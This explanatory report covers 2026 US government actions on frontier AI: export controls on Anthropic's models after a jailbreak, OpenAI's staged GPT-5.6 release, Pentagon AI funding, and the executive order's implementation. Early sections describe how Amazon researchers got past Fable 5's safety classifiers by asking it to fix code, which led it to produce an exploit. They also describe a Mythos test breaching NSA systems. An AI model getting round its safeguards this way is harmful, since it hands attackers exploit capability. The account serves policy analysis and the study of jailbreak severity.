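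The controls applied inside the United States because export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Under the letter, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco use Fable 5, just as if she had been in Toronto. The same applied to its own foreign employees, some of whom it might have needed to fix the safeguards.

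The letter took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. According to an official cited by Defense One (2026), the NSA's red teams, which attack government systems to find their weaknesses, also lost access to Mythos.

The letter said officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Lutnick did not describe any incident or explain how these services would get access. Anthropic already barred users in China. The company heard about the jailbreak only in conversation.

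### The dispute over the jailbreak

The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 found several flaws this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

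Anthropic later ran the same tests on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model tested, even Anthropic's older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and found that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask.

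Fable 5's design explains how the two sides could disagree about whether the same behaviour meant its safeguards had failed. Anthropic had set the model's classifiers to block clearly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a search for security flaws. It also blocked a wide range of requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got past the classifiers would usually get answers only to those. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique had done no more than this. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

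Anthropic also argued that probably no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It wrote that if any narrow bypass justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models. But it said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that this jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do, and the government published nothing to rebut it. But the comparison does not show how secure Fable 5 was. Officials could reasonably worry that if one simple request got past the model's safeguards, a more dangerous one might too.

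### How access returned

Talks began the next day. Co-founder Tom Brown and policy chief Sarah Heck represented Anthropic. On Sunday 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse.

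Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Anthropic passed these to an older model. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". But a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had at first judged the company's changes inadequate and made it do more.

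Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter reserved Lutnick's right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

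Anthropic announced four commitments to the government as access returned:

- to give officials expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and report them to the government;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

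The first promise resembles the executive order's preview, though the company made it a month before the framework was due. Lutnick's letter of 26 June also mentioned a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. It is unclear whether he made any of these promises a condition of lifting the controls. Anthropic no longer needed a licence after 30 June, but it still coordinated with officials before giving Mythos 5 to more partners.

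### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal powers, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. The bureau does this in an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without public notice or comment. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

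The weakest point in the department's case was the idea that a person who uses a model receives an export. The user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's trained parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought existing law did not cover it.

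The department could argue that the answers reveal the technology, because a rival can use them to copy the model through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this argument. It compares the model to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. An expert can, with effort, work back from object code to the human-readable source code, but the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

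In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests a better argument for the government. Some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. This argument would fit the government's fear, but Lutnick's letter covered all foreign use of the models, including help with a school timetable, which is far more than the argument would support. The regulation on military intelligence was also an odd basis for a worldwide rule, because that regulation concerns specific countries and the letter applied even to Britain and Canada.

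Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground" and might raise free-speech problems, since courts have treated published code as protected speech. Legion, a legal technology start-up with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June after losing access to Fable 5. It dropped the case once it regained access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court did not rule on whether the letter was lawful.

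### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which the company had been showing to the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American company before a launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

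OpenAI's tests partly support that description. On the ExploitBench benchmark, the most powerful version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. It also found flaws in the browsers Chromium and Firefox, but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested.

The limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) goes further, reporting that the government approved the roughly 20 partner companies. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a general release, but objected to making it "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief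 executive, began his announcement with "Bad news", as quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official disputed the term, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. According to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (2026), Altman said that day that the company had made "many changes" during the talks, without naming any, and that government testing was good if it was "understandable, fair and quick".

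The sequence resembled the executive order's, with about a month of government access followed by a release to trusted partners. But the order does not provide for officials to hold back the public release afterwards. The classified threshold also did not exist yet, so the NSA could not have formally determined that GPT-5.6 was a covered frontier model.

### Why the clause against licensing did not apply

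The White House official who denied giving OpenAI permission cited the order's clause against mandatory licensing. Yet less than four weeks earlier, the government had required Anthropic to have such a licence.

The clause did not prevent this, because it does not affect powers under other laws, and Lutnick relied on the 2018 statute and its regulations. His letter was unlawful only if it exceeded those laws.

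OpenAI agreed to a White House request, so officials did not need to invoke a legal power, and no licence was involved. The company could have refused, but it had just seen the government restrict Anthropic's models.

Officials connected the export controls with the order. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that some complained Anthropic had failed to "honor" it, although the order had placed no duty on the company and the framework was still unwritten. Anthropic says it had explicit government approval to release Fable 5. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway, according to S&P Global (2026). This gives companies a good reason to volunteer, but it makes participation less voluntary than the order's text suggests.

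### Security, retaliation or improvisation

Officials had reasons for fear besides Amazon's report. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. According to Tom's Hardware, this happened in an authorised test in which Mythos worked with other tools. Anyone who knew of that result might take even a minor jailbreak of a related model seriously, but the test does not show that Amazon's technique gave users the same abilities.

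The government was also worried about who had Mythos. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, it had approved a list of 111 organisations before Anthropic disclosed about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company's access when asked, but the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. This helps explain why Lutnick's letter covered Mythos 5, which the public could not use. However, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports an Anthropic spokesperson's statement that officials had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

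The main evidence for retaliation is the administration's earlier treatment of Anthropic. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the administration's measures against Anthropic in February and March were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The ruling did not concern the export controls. Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, and an administration official told Axios, "They screwed us."

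But Sacks and a White House official denied any link with the Pentagon dispute, and Bessent and Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had been trying to repair relations with Anthropic. Lutnick also lifted the controls within three weeks, after technical changes. Retaliation is less likely to have been the main motive because the government also made a request to OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the administration. It remains possible, because OpenAI received its request before launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product already on sale.

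Improvisation best explains how the government acted. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, because "is informed" letters do not require it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government used blunt tools because it had no standard way to evaluate a model's risks and no proportionate remedy. Officials could have used such tools out of genuine fear, and distrust left over from the Pentagon dispute may have made them less willing to accept Amodei's assurances.

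The two sides also had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things, but high on the last, because anyone might think of asking a model to read some code and fix it.

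## June to December 2026: the dispute over money for military AI

Neither directive came with any money, so the Pentagon had to carry them out with funds that Congress had already approved. The war with Iran was using up the accounts that pay for training, repairs and many software licences. In the War on the Rocks article of 9 July, Lackey argued that this shortage threatened to stall the president's AI policy "before it begins". For the budget year that ended on 30 September, he had a good case about the planning software that military headquarters use. But the Pentagon had other sources of money for most of its AI strategy, and it had not yet committed much of the largest one.

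### How the Pentagon pays for AI

Congress gives the Pentagon money in separate accounts, each for a particular purpose and a limited time. Research money pays for developing and testing new systems, and officials have two years to commit it. Procurement money, which usually lasts three years, buys equipment such as drones and servers. Operations and maintenance money pays for training, fuel, repairs and recurring services, and generally lasts one year. The government's fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September, so most of the operating money for fiscal year 2026 expired on 30 September 2026.

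The Pentagon's budget has no separate account for AI. If a regional headquarters wants to use a planning program that a company developed at its own expense, the Pentagon might use research money to connect the program to classified data and procurement money to buy the servers. The headquarters would pay the yearly subscription with operations and maintenance money, as it does for other services. If fuel prices rise in June, the commander can cover the increase by canceling an exercise, putting off repairs or letting the subscription lapse.

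These divisions suit ships better than software, because developers keep changing a program after delivery, so it is hard to say where development ends and maintenance begins. Congress has let a few programmes pay for development, purchase and upkeep from a single software appropriation. Lackey writes that this is still "a limited pilot" and that the Pentagon buys most of the command tools already in use with operations and maintenance money. The House Armed Services Committee put a section on reforming software budgets into its defence bill for 2027.

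The House's 2027 spending bill would give the operating accounts $335 billion, $41 billion more than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That puts the 2026 figure at about $294 billion. Research and procurement together received $313.4 billion of the $838.7 billion total in 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*.

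The Pentagon can have a large balance and still run short of operating money because officials cannot freely move money between accounts. It began fiscal year 2026 with $382.4 billion in uncommitted money from earlier years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. But it could use that money only for the purposes Congress had specified, such as research, weapons, shipbuilding and construction.

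### "Subject to the availability of appropriations"

Both directives contain the words "subject to the availability of appropriations", so an agency has to carry out a task only as far as it has money from Congress for that kind of spending. Officials who commit money they do not have generally violate the Antideficiency Act. A commander who had run out of money for licences could not sign a contract and ask Congress to pay for it later, even to meet a White House deadline.

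The clause matters little for much of NSPM-11, because most of the tasks with deadlines are policies, plans and testing methods, which existing staff can write. But building high-security computing centres costs much more than writing a roadmap for them, and giving staff the latest frontier models "without delay" takes contracts and computing power. When money is short, agencies have to choose which of these to postpone.

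### Lackey's argument

Lackey reasons in four steps:

- The two directives require AI software.
- The Pentagon buys that software with operations and maintenance money.
- The Iran war has drained those accounts.
- The White House's emergency budget request of 24 June contains no dedicated money for the software.

He concludes that companies might receive no meaningful new awards for AI before the fiscal year ended, even though their products worked and the president had told the military to adopt AI.

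The emergency request was a supplemental, an addition to a budget Congress had already passed. It totaled $87.6 billion, including $67.1 billion for the Pentagon. The Pentagon's share included $17.3 billion for operating costs and $21 billion for munitions. The item closest to AI software was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no explanation of what the money would buy.

Lackey would prefer Congress to add a line to the supplemental specifically for AI software. He also suggests two steps that need no new law. OMB could direct towards AI software some of the $152 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend in 2026 from an earlier reconciliation law. (Reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority.) The Pentagon could also use its reprogramming authority to move limited amounts between accounts.

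Lackey is chief operating officer of Onebrief, a company that sells AI planning software to several of the military's combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. He discloses this in the article and says he wants Congress to refill the accounts whether Onebrief or its competitors get the orders. Anyone can check his budget figures, but his interest is a reason for more caution about his statement that commands buy most of their tools with operating money, because he gives no figures for it. His interest may also explain his preference for a named line, which would protect his industry's sales from commanders who wanted to spend the money elsewhere.

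### Whether the directives require the software

Executive Order 14409 is mainly about cybersecurity and does not require the Pentagon to buy any particular product, so Lackey's description of it as "mandating rapid AI adoption" is loose.

NSPM-11 supports Lackey better, since it requires the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly and to update its purchasing by 3 October. But the Pentagon could give its staff the latest models through GenAI.mil and its agreements with eight suppliers without any command buying a planning program like Onebrief's. A command told to find missions where AI would help might well choose planning, so the memorandum encourages such purchases but does not require them.

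### How far the war drained the accounts

Trump signed the full-year spending law for 2026 on 3 February, less than four weeks before the war began on 28 February, so Congress had not budgeted for it. Estimates of the cost then varied:

| Date | Source | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| May | Jules Hurst, then acting Pentagon comptroller | $29 billion, which the Pentagon said was incomplete |
| 23 June | CSIS | About $40 billion |
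| 30 June | Russell Vought, director of OMB | About $30 billion |
| 21 July | Hegseth | $37.5 billion |

According to Park's *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request*, the CSIS figure was higher than Vought's partly because it included $4 billion to $9.4 billion for repairing damaged bases. The Pentagon had not decided whether to rebuild all of them. *‘Without these funds, we face critical shortfalls’* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Hegseth gave the July figure to the Senate Appropriations Committee and warned of "critical shortfalls" without more money.

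Not all of this came out of the operating accounts, because the Pentagon buys missiles with procurement money. Park attributes $7.6 billion of Vought's $30 billion to munitions. The remaining $22 billion or so would be about 8 percent of the 2026 operating budget, and Hegseth's later total might raise that to 10 percent. These percentages are probably a little high, because some of the money was to replace lost aircraft and equipment. So "drained" is too strong a word for the accounts as a whole.

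A gap of 8 percent can still do a lot of damage, because much of the operating budget pays for civilian salaries and contracts that officials can't quickly stop, and the war began five months into the fiscal year. The cuts therefore fall on whatever is easiest to postpone. Lackey reports that Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, said the service was already cutting exercises, flying hours and recruit training. A service making such cuts may well delay a new software contract too, but Lackey does not name a command that had delayed or cancelled one.

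The administration asked Congress to let it move $4.3 billion between 2026 accounts, mostly to Army personnel and operations. Park thinks this was probably because the Army was growing sooner than planned, not because of the war. More money for software in a war supplemental would not have relieved the pressure from that growth.

### What the supplemental request contained

Reuters reported on 24 June that most of the $87.6 billion was for "urgent needs" related to the war, in Zengerle (2026), *White House asks Congress for $87.6 billion, mostly for Iran war*. The White House had described its request that way. Park goes through it line by line and puts war costs at only about a third of the total. These are the ten lines for the Pentagon, with Park's estimate of the part due to the war:

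| Purpose | Request ($ billion) | War costs ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions | 21.0 | 7.6 |
| Operational costs | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Other classified programmes | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| Cybersecurity and autonomy | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| Tracking of moving targets, and a space data network | 4.0 | 0 |
| Drones | 2.4 | 0 |
| Readiness | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Fuel | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Administration priorities | 1.2 | 0 |
| National Guard support | 0.8 | 0.4 |
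| Total | 67.1 | 30.0 |

The split is partly guesswork because the White House gave few details for the Pentagon's lines. Park also chose the amounts to add up to Vought's $30 billion, so the table is not independent evidence of what the war cost. It is more useful as a guide to the administration's priorities. More than half of the Pentagon's money would have gone to things other than the war, including drones and satellite networks that the military wants for future conflicts. AI software would have fit among these items, but the White House did not include it.

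The line for cybersecurity and autonomy may have covered some AI. CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* reports that Hegseth, in written testimony, listed "almost $12 billion" for drones, target tracking, satellite networks, advanced computing and other priorities. The lines for drones, for tracking and the space network, and for cybersecurity and autonomy add up to $11.5 billion, so the advanced computing was probably in the cybersecurity and autonomy line. But Park expects most of that line to pay for developing future capabilities, so it would have been little help to a headquarters that needed to renew a subscription in September.

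Lackey concedes that supplementals rarely have a named line for software, and that some of the general relief for operating costs might reach AI without one. He still thinks one is needed because commanders would spend the relief on training, flying and maintenance first. The $4.3 billion reprogramming request supports his argument, since officials used that flexibility mainly for soldiers and operations.

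But a named budget line would also stop a commander from restoring flying hours when those mattered more. Lackey says the commands most in need of faster decisions are often the least able to pay for the tools. He does not show that the tools are worth more to them than the training they would give up, which would take evidence of how much the software improves a headquarters' planning.

### Money outside the operating accounts

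The Department of War's January strategy drew on existing programmes, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (the reconciliation law of July 2025) and a "Joint Acceleration Reserve". The memorandum describes the reserve as an expanded "budget withhold", apparently meaning money that the Pentagon's leaders hold back from its components and release for their own priorities. Hegseth gave no amount for any of these sources.

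He also used the budget to press commanders to adopt AI. Exercises that made no meaningful use of it would have their funding reviewed. Future funding for AI projects would depend mainly on how much people used the systems and how much the systems helped with missions. A popular planning tool might do well under this rule, but a command would first have to find the money to try it.

The 2025 law was by far the largest of the named sources. It gave defence about $157 billion, which the Pentagon may commit up to fiscal year 2029, according to CSIS. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed "a mere 50 percent" almost a year after the law passed. That left roughly $78 billion available at about the time of Lackey's article. Democratic senators cited the unspent money when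 they questioned the supplemental.

Lackey was right that OMB controls the release of this money, but OMB cannot change the purposes Congress set for it. The Congressional Research Service explains that the law funded some broad purposes and some specific weapons. Officials could buy planning software only with funds whose purpose was broad enough to cover it. The money did not expire on 30 September, so they did not need to buy the software by then.

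One-time money is a poor way to pay for a subscription. A command can use servers for years after buying them, but it has to renew a licence every year, including after the reconciliation money has gone. The Senate committee made a similar point about weapons when it called for "steady, predictable, and consistent funding increases" instead of "one-time infusions of cash".

### Command software and the whole AI strategy

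The title of Lackey's article, *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, is much broader than his evidence, which concerns software that commands pay for from their 2026 operating budgets. He is probably right that those budgets were tight and that the money for software in them was not protected, but he may overstate how badly the war had depleted them.

The January strategy covered much more than command software, and its seven projects could draw on research budgets and the reconciliation law. The Pentagon could therefore still develop the systems if operating money ran short, but a shortage could slow their later spread to ordinary units, which would have to pay to use them.

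A better argument for the broad claim concerns 2027, though Lackey mentions it only briefly. The administration asked for a defence budget of $1.5 trillion but wanted Congress to provide $350 billion of it through another reconciliation bill. About $103 billion of that $350 billion was for "next-generation technology and autonomy", a category that covers AI, low-cost autonomous systems and defences against drones. *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says that if the bill failed, the Pentagon would have to choose between expensive conventional weapons and its newer autonomous ones.

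It is impossible to say how much of the $103 billion was for AI software. All of it was in accounts that the defence secretary's office manages, and CSIS found little public information about what those accounts would pay for. Still, the administration had put a large part of its spending on AI and autonomy into a bill that Congress might never pass.

### The House votes of 22 July

On 22 July the House passed the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, by 216 votes to 212. The bill provides no money, although Michigan Public's *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars* calls it a funding bill. An authorisation act sets policy, approves programmes and recommends how much to spend on them, but the Pentagon cannot spend anything until Congress also passes an appropriations act. Even if the bill had ordered every command to adopt AI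 planning software, paying for it would have required an appropriation. The bill authorised about $1.15 trillion. Its figures left out the $350 billion, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) notes.

The Senate had not passed its own version. On 14 July, senators voted 50 to 46 to begin work on it, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats blocked the motion because they opposed the Iran war and objected to a large rise in defence spending alongside cuts to other programmes.

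The House also adopted a $95 billion budget plan on 22 July, by 216 votes to 214. It included $60 billion for the Pentagon, $13 billion for other national security needs, $12 billion for farmers and $10 billion for changes to voting law, according to *House Republicans adopt $95 billion package for the Iran war* (Mascaro, 2026). This plan did not provide money either. It set how much committees could spend in a reconciliation bill, which both chambers would then have to pass.

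Republicans had turned to reconciliation because Democrats were unlikely to support the supplemental. The $60 billion for the Pentagon was meant to cover most of its share of the supplemental, and was about a sixth of the $350 billion that the administration wanted for 2027. Jodey Arrington, chairman of the House Budget Committee, described the plan as "Just bullets and bombs to finish the job." Committees that followed that description would have had little reason to add a line for AI software.

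### The failure of the $350 billion plan

Senators in charge of spending had doubted the $350 billion plan from the start of the summer. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported on 10 June that they saw poor prospects for another defence reconciliation bill. Congress passed a $70 billion reconciliation law that month, but the money was for immigration enforcement and border security. The committees that wrote the regular defence bills left out the $350 billion, according to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026).

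In August the Senate postponed its vote on the smaller $60 billion plan until after the summer recess. Majority Leader John Thune and other Republicans were reluctant to attempt it before the midterm elections. Some senators wanted more for defence, while others wanted cuts elsewhere to pay for it or disliked the voting provisions. On 28 October, *FY 2027 Defense Funding* (Daniels, 2026) still listed reconciliation among the matters Congress had to consider after the elections.

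Democrats won the midterms by a wide margin, so Republicans had only until January to pass a bill without them. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He thought a smaller bill might still cover the budget gap left by operations in Iran and Venezuela. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" to decide on reconciliation, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

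### The stopgap law

The Pentagon started fiscal year 2027 without a full-year budget. It has begun 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 under a stopgap law or a government shutdown. Congress passed the 2027 stopgap early, with the Senate approving it by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August and the House by 370 to 48 on 1 September, and Trump signed it on 2 September. The law kept most programmes at 2026 spending levels until 11 December and barred the Pentagon from starting new production or speeding up existing production, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

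The law brought some relief for command software, because commands began to receive a new year's operating money on 1 October and could renew licences they already had. Starting anything new was harder, because the Pentagon generally cannot fund "new start" programmes under a stopgap unless Congress makes an exception. A command that had put off its first purchase of a planning tool in September might therefore have had to wait again. The new money also came at the rate Congress had set before the war.

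### The spending bills for 2027

The House Appropriations Committee approved a defence spending bill of about $1.07 trillion in June. The committee lists "advancing" Executive Order 14409 among the ways the bill carries out Trump's priorities, but gives no amount. The bill includes more than $2.9 billion for strengthening defence manufacturing and bringing in new technology, according to Breaking Defense's *House appropriators release 1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (2026). The committee's Democrats point out that it also allows a $1 billion cut on the assumption that AI will save the Pentagon money. AI might eventually save commands staff time, but they would have to pay for the software first.

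The Senate Appropriations Committee published its bill in November, with about the same total. The bill included in the regular budget nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested through reconciliation. Most of that went to weapons. The committee's *Defense, 2027* highlights $40.6 billion for long-term munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system and $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter.

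The bill also adds $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which works on drones, and $2 billion for a task force that defends against them. Together these come to about 5 percent of the $103 billion that the administration had wanted for technology and autonomy. The committee funded much of the munitions request but only a small part of the request for newer technology. It specified one increase for software, $170 million to develop and integrate programs for air and missile defence, but this is not a general fund that commands could use to buy AI tools.

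Neither bill had become law by Monday 7 December, four days before the stopgap was due to expire. Negotiators had failed to reach a deal over the weekend, according to Cohen (2026) in *BGOV Budget*, but lawmakers expected the text of both a spending bill and the defence policy bill that day. Trump again asked for $1.5 trillion. Officials at a defence conference in California were hoping for much less, in the form of extra money for munitions in another stopgap. Hurst put the need at $45 billion. The White House had also asked for exceptions in the next stopgap for Golden Dome and a new battleship.

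Congress had still not passed the June supplemental, and the Pentagon had finished fiscal year 2026 without the named budget line that Lackey wanted. The stopgap mostly continued existing budgets, so AI software had no new appropriation of its own. Commands were still paying for much of the software from the same accounts as fuel and repairs.

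## July to December 2026: how agencies carried out the executive order

Executive Order 14409 came with no new money, but its main tasks needed staff time more than extra spending, and agencies finished them roughly on schedule. Officials completed the voluntary framework and then refused to publish it, and critics concluded that the government was licensing frontier models in secret. These are the results for the four tasks that matter most outside the government:

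| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding directives on civilian federal systems | 2 July | CISA issued one on 10 June |
| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | 2 July | The White House announced it on 14 July, already at work |
| Classified benchmarking process and threshold | 1 August | Both classified; the official who announced the framework's completion did not mention them |
| Voluntary framework | 1 August | Final text dated 31 July; unpublished |

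### CISA's directive

Binding Operational Directive 26-04 sets deadlines for civilian agencies to repair known flaws in their software. CISA (2026) based the deadlines on four criteria: whether outsiders can reach the system over the internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage it would do. Agencies must repair a flaw within three days if it meets at least three of these criteria, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

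If criminals are using an automated tool to exploit a flaw in a web server, an agency with that server on the public internet has three days to repair the flaw. If the server is on an internal network and attackers have to work by hand, the flaw meets at most two criteria and the agency has longer. CISA found that only 1 percent of agencies' flaws fell under the three-day rule and that more than 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade. The directive therefore lets agencies with few security staff postpone most repairs and concentrate on the worst flaws.

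The directive came only eight days after the order, so CISA had probably started preparing it earlier. CISA's notice does not mention the order, but Chris Butera, the agency's acting head of cybersecurity, told reporters that the directive "expedites and prioritizes the cyber defense" of civilian federal systems, almost word for word what Trump had asked for. Butera also said that AI lets attackers find and exploit flaws so fast that agencies can no longer take weeks to fix them, a reason that fits the order.

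Agencies had 60 days to update their procedures and 180 days, until 7 December, to put the new processes into practice. The directive also affects companies, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, gave its suppliers the same date to adopt matching rules. By October CISA was setting very short deadlines for fixing particular flaws. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that CISA had given agencies until Thursday to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

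The order also told CISA to expand AI-enabled defensive tools and widen access to them, but Directive 26-04 does neither. CISA has no power to bind local bodies or private companies, so it only encouraged them to follow the same approach. There is no public record of a later binding directive under the order, or of which hospitals, banks or utilities received advanced models through CISA.

A coalition of outside experts urged CISA to go further and write a directive on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves (Starks, 2026, *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*). Hackers had attacked this kind of equipment at water utilities over the summer. But government auditors had found that federal agencies were not taking security steps that were already mandatory, so a new directive could not help much until those agencies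 followed the existing rules.

On 16 October CISA and the NSA led the publication of security guidance for AI developers. It recommends independent testing and stronger controls on sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test their models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the government's most detailed advice on the subject. Unlike the order's 30-day preview, the guidance covers accidents during a developer's own tests, but it is voluntary.

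### Gold Eagle

The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, twelve days after the deadline. Officials said it had already begun to receive and rank reports of flaws (White House, 2026), so the Treasury may have formed it on time.

People outside the government can use a platform called the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment to report flaws they find with AI. Officials worked on it with the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Gold Eagle also looks for flaws itself. A senior White House official said it would use closed models from the leading developers, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Treasury, which was running the project, had said earlier in the year that it was ending its use of Claude, another Anthropic model. The Pentagon,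 a partner in the project, was still defending in court its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

The White House credited "open-source software partners" and critical infrastructure companies with building the system but did not name any of them. Open-source projects are the obvious place to start, because many companies sell products containing open-source code they have not documented. After hackers exploited the logging tool Log4j in 2021, CISA and private companies needed months to find and fix the affected software. If Gold Eagle gets a flaw in a shared component fixed before attackers find it, everyone who installs the update benefits, including organisations that have never heard of Gold Eagle.

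Companies take part voluntarily (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026), but the terms of their participation are not public. Two weeks after the launch, Mayer Brown (2026) was still listing important open questions for clients. Gold Eagle's funding is also unclear. Officials said that it used the government's "existing authorities and resources", which fits the Congressional Research Service's finding that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it. A clearinghouse without its own budget has to borrow staff from short-staffed agencies.

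The announcement gave no figures for flaws found or repaired. The White House official described the growth in discoveries as a "step function change", which explains why the government wanted a clearinghouse but doesn't show how well it works. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, thought existing channels for sharing information could probably handle some AI threats. He suggested that an AI-written phishing email might need much the same response as any other phishing email.

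### The unpublished framework

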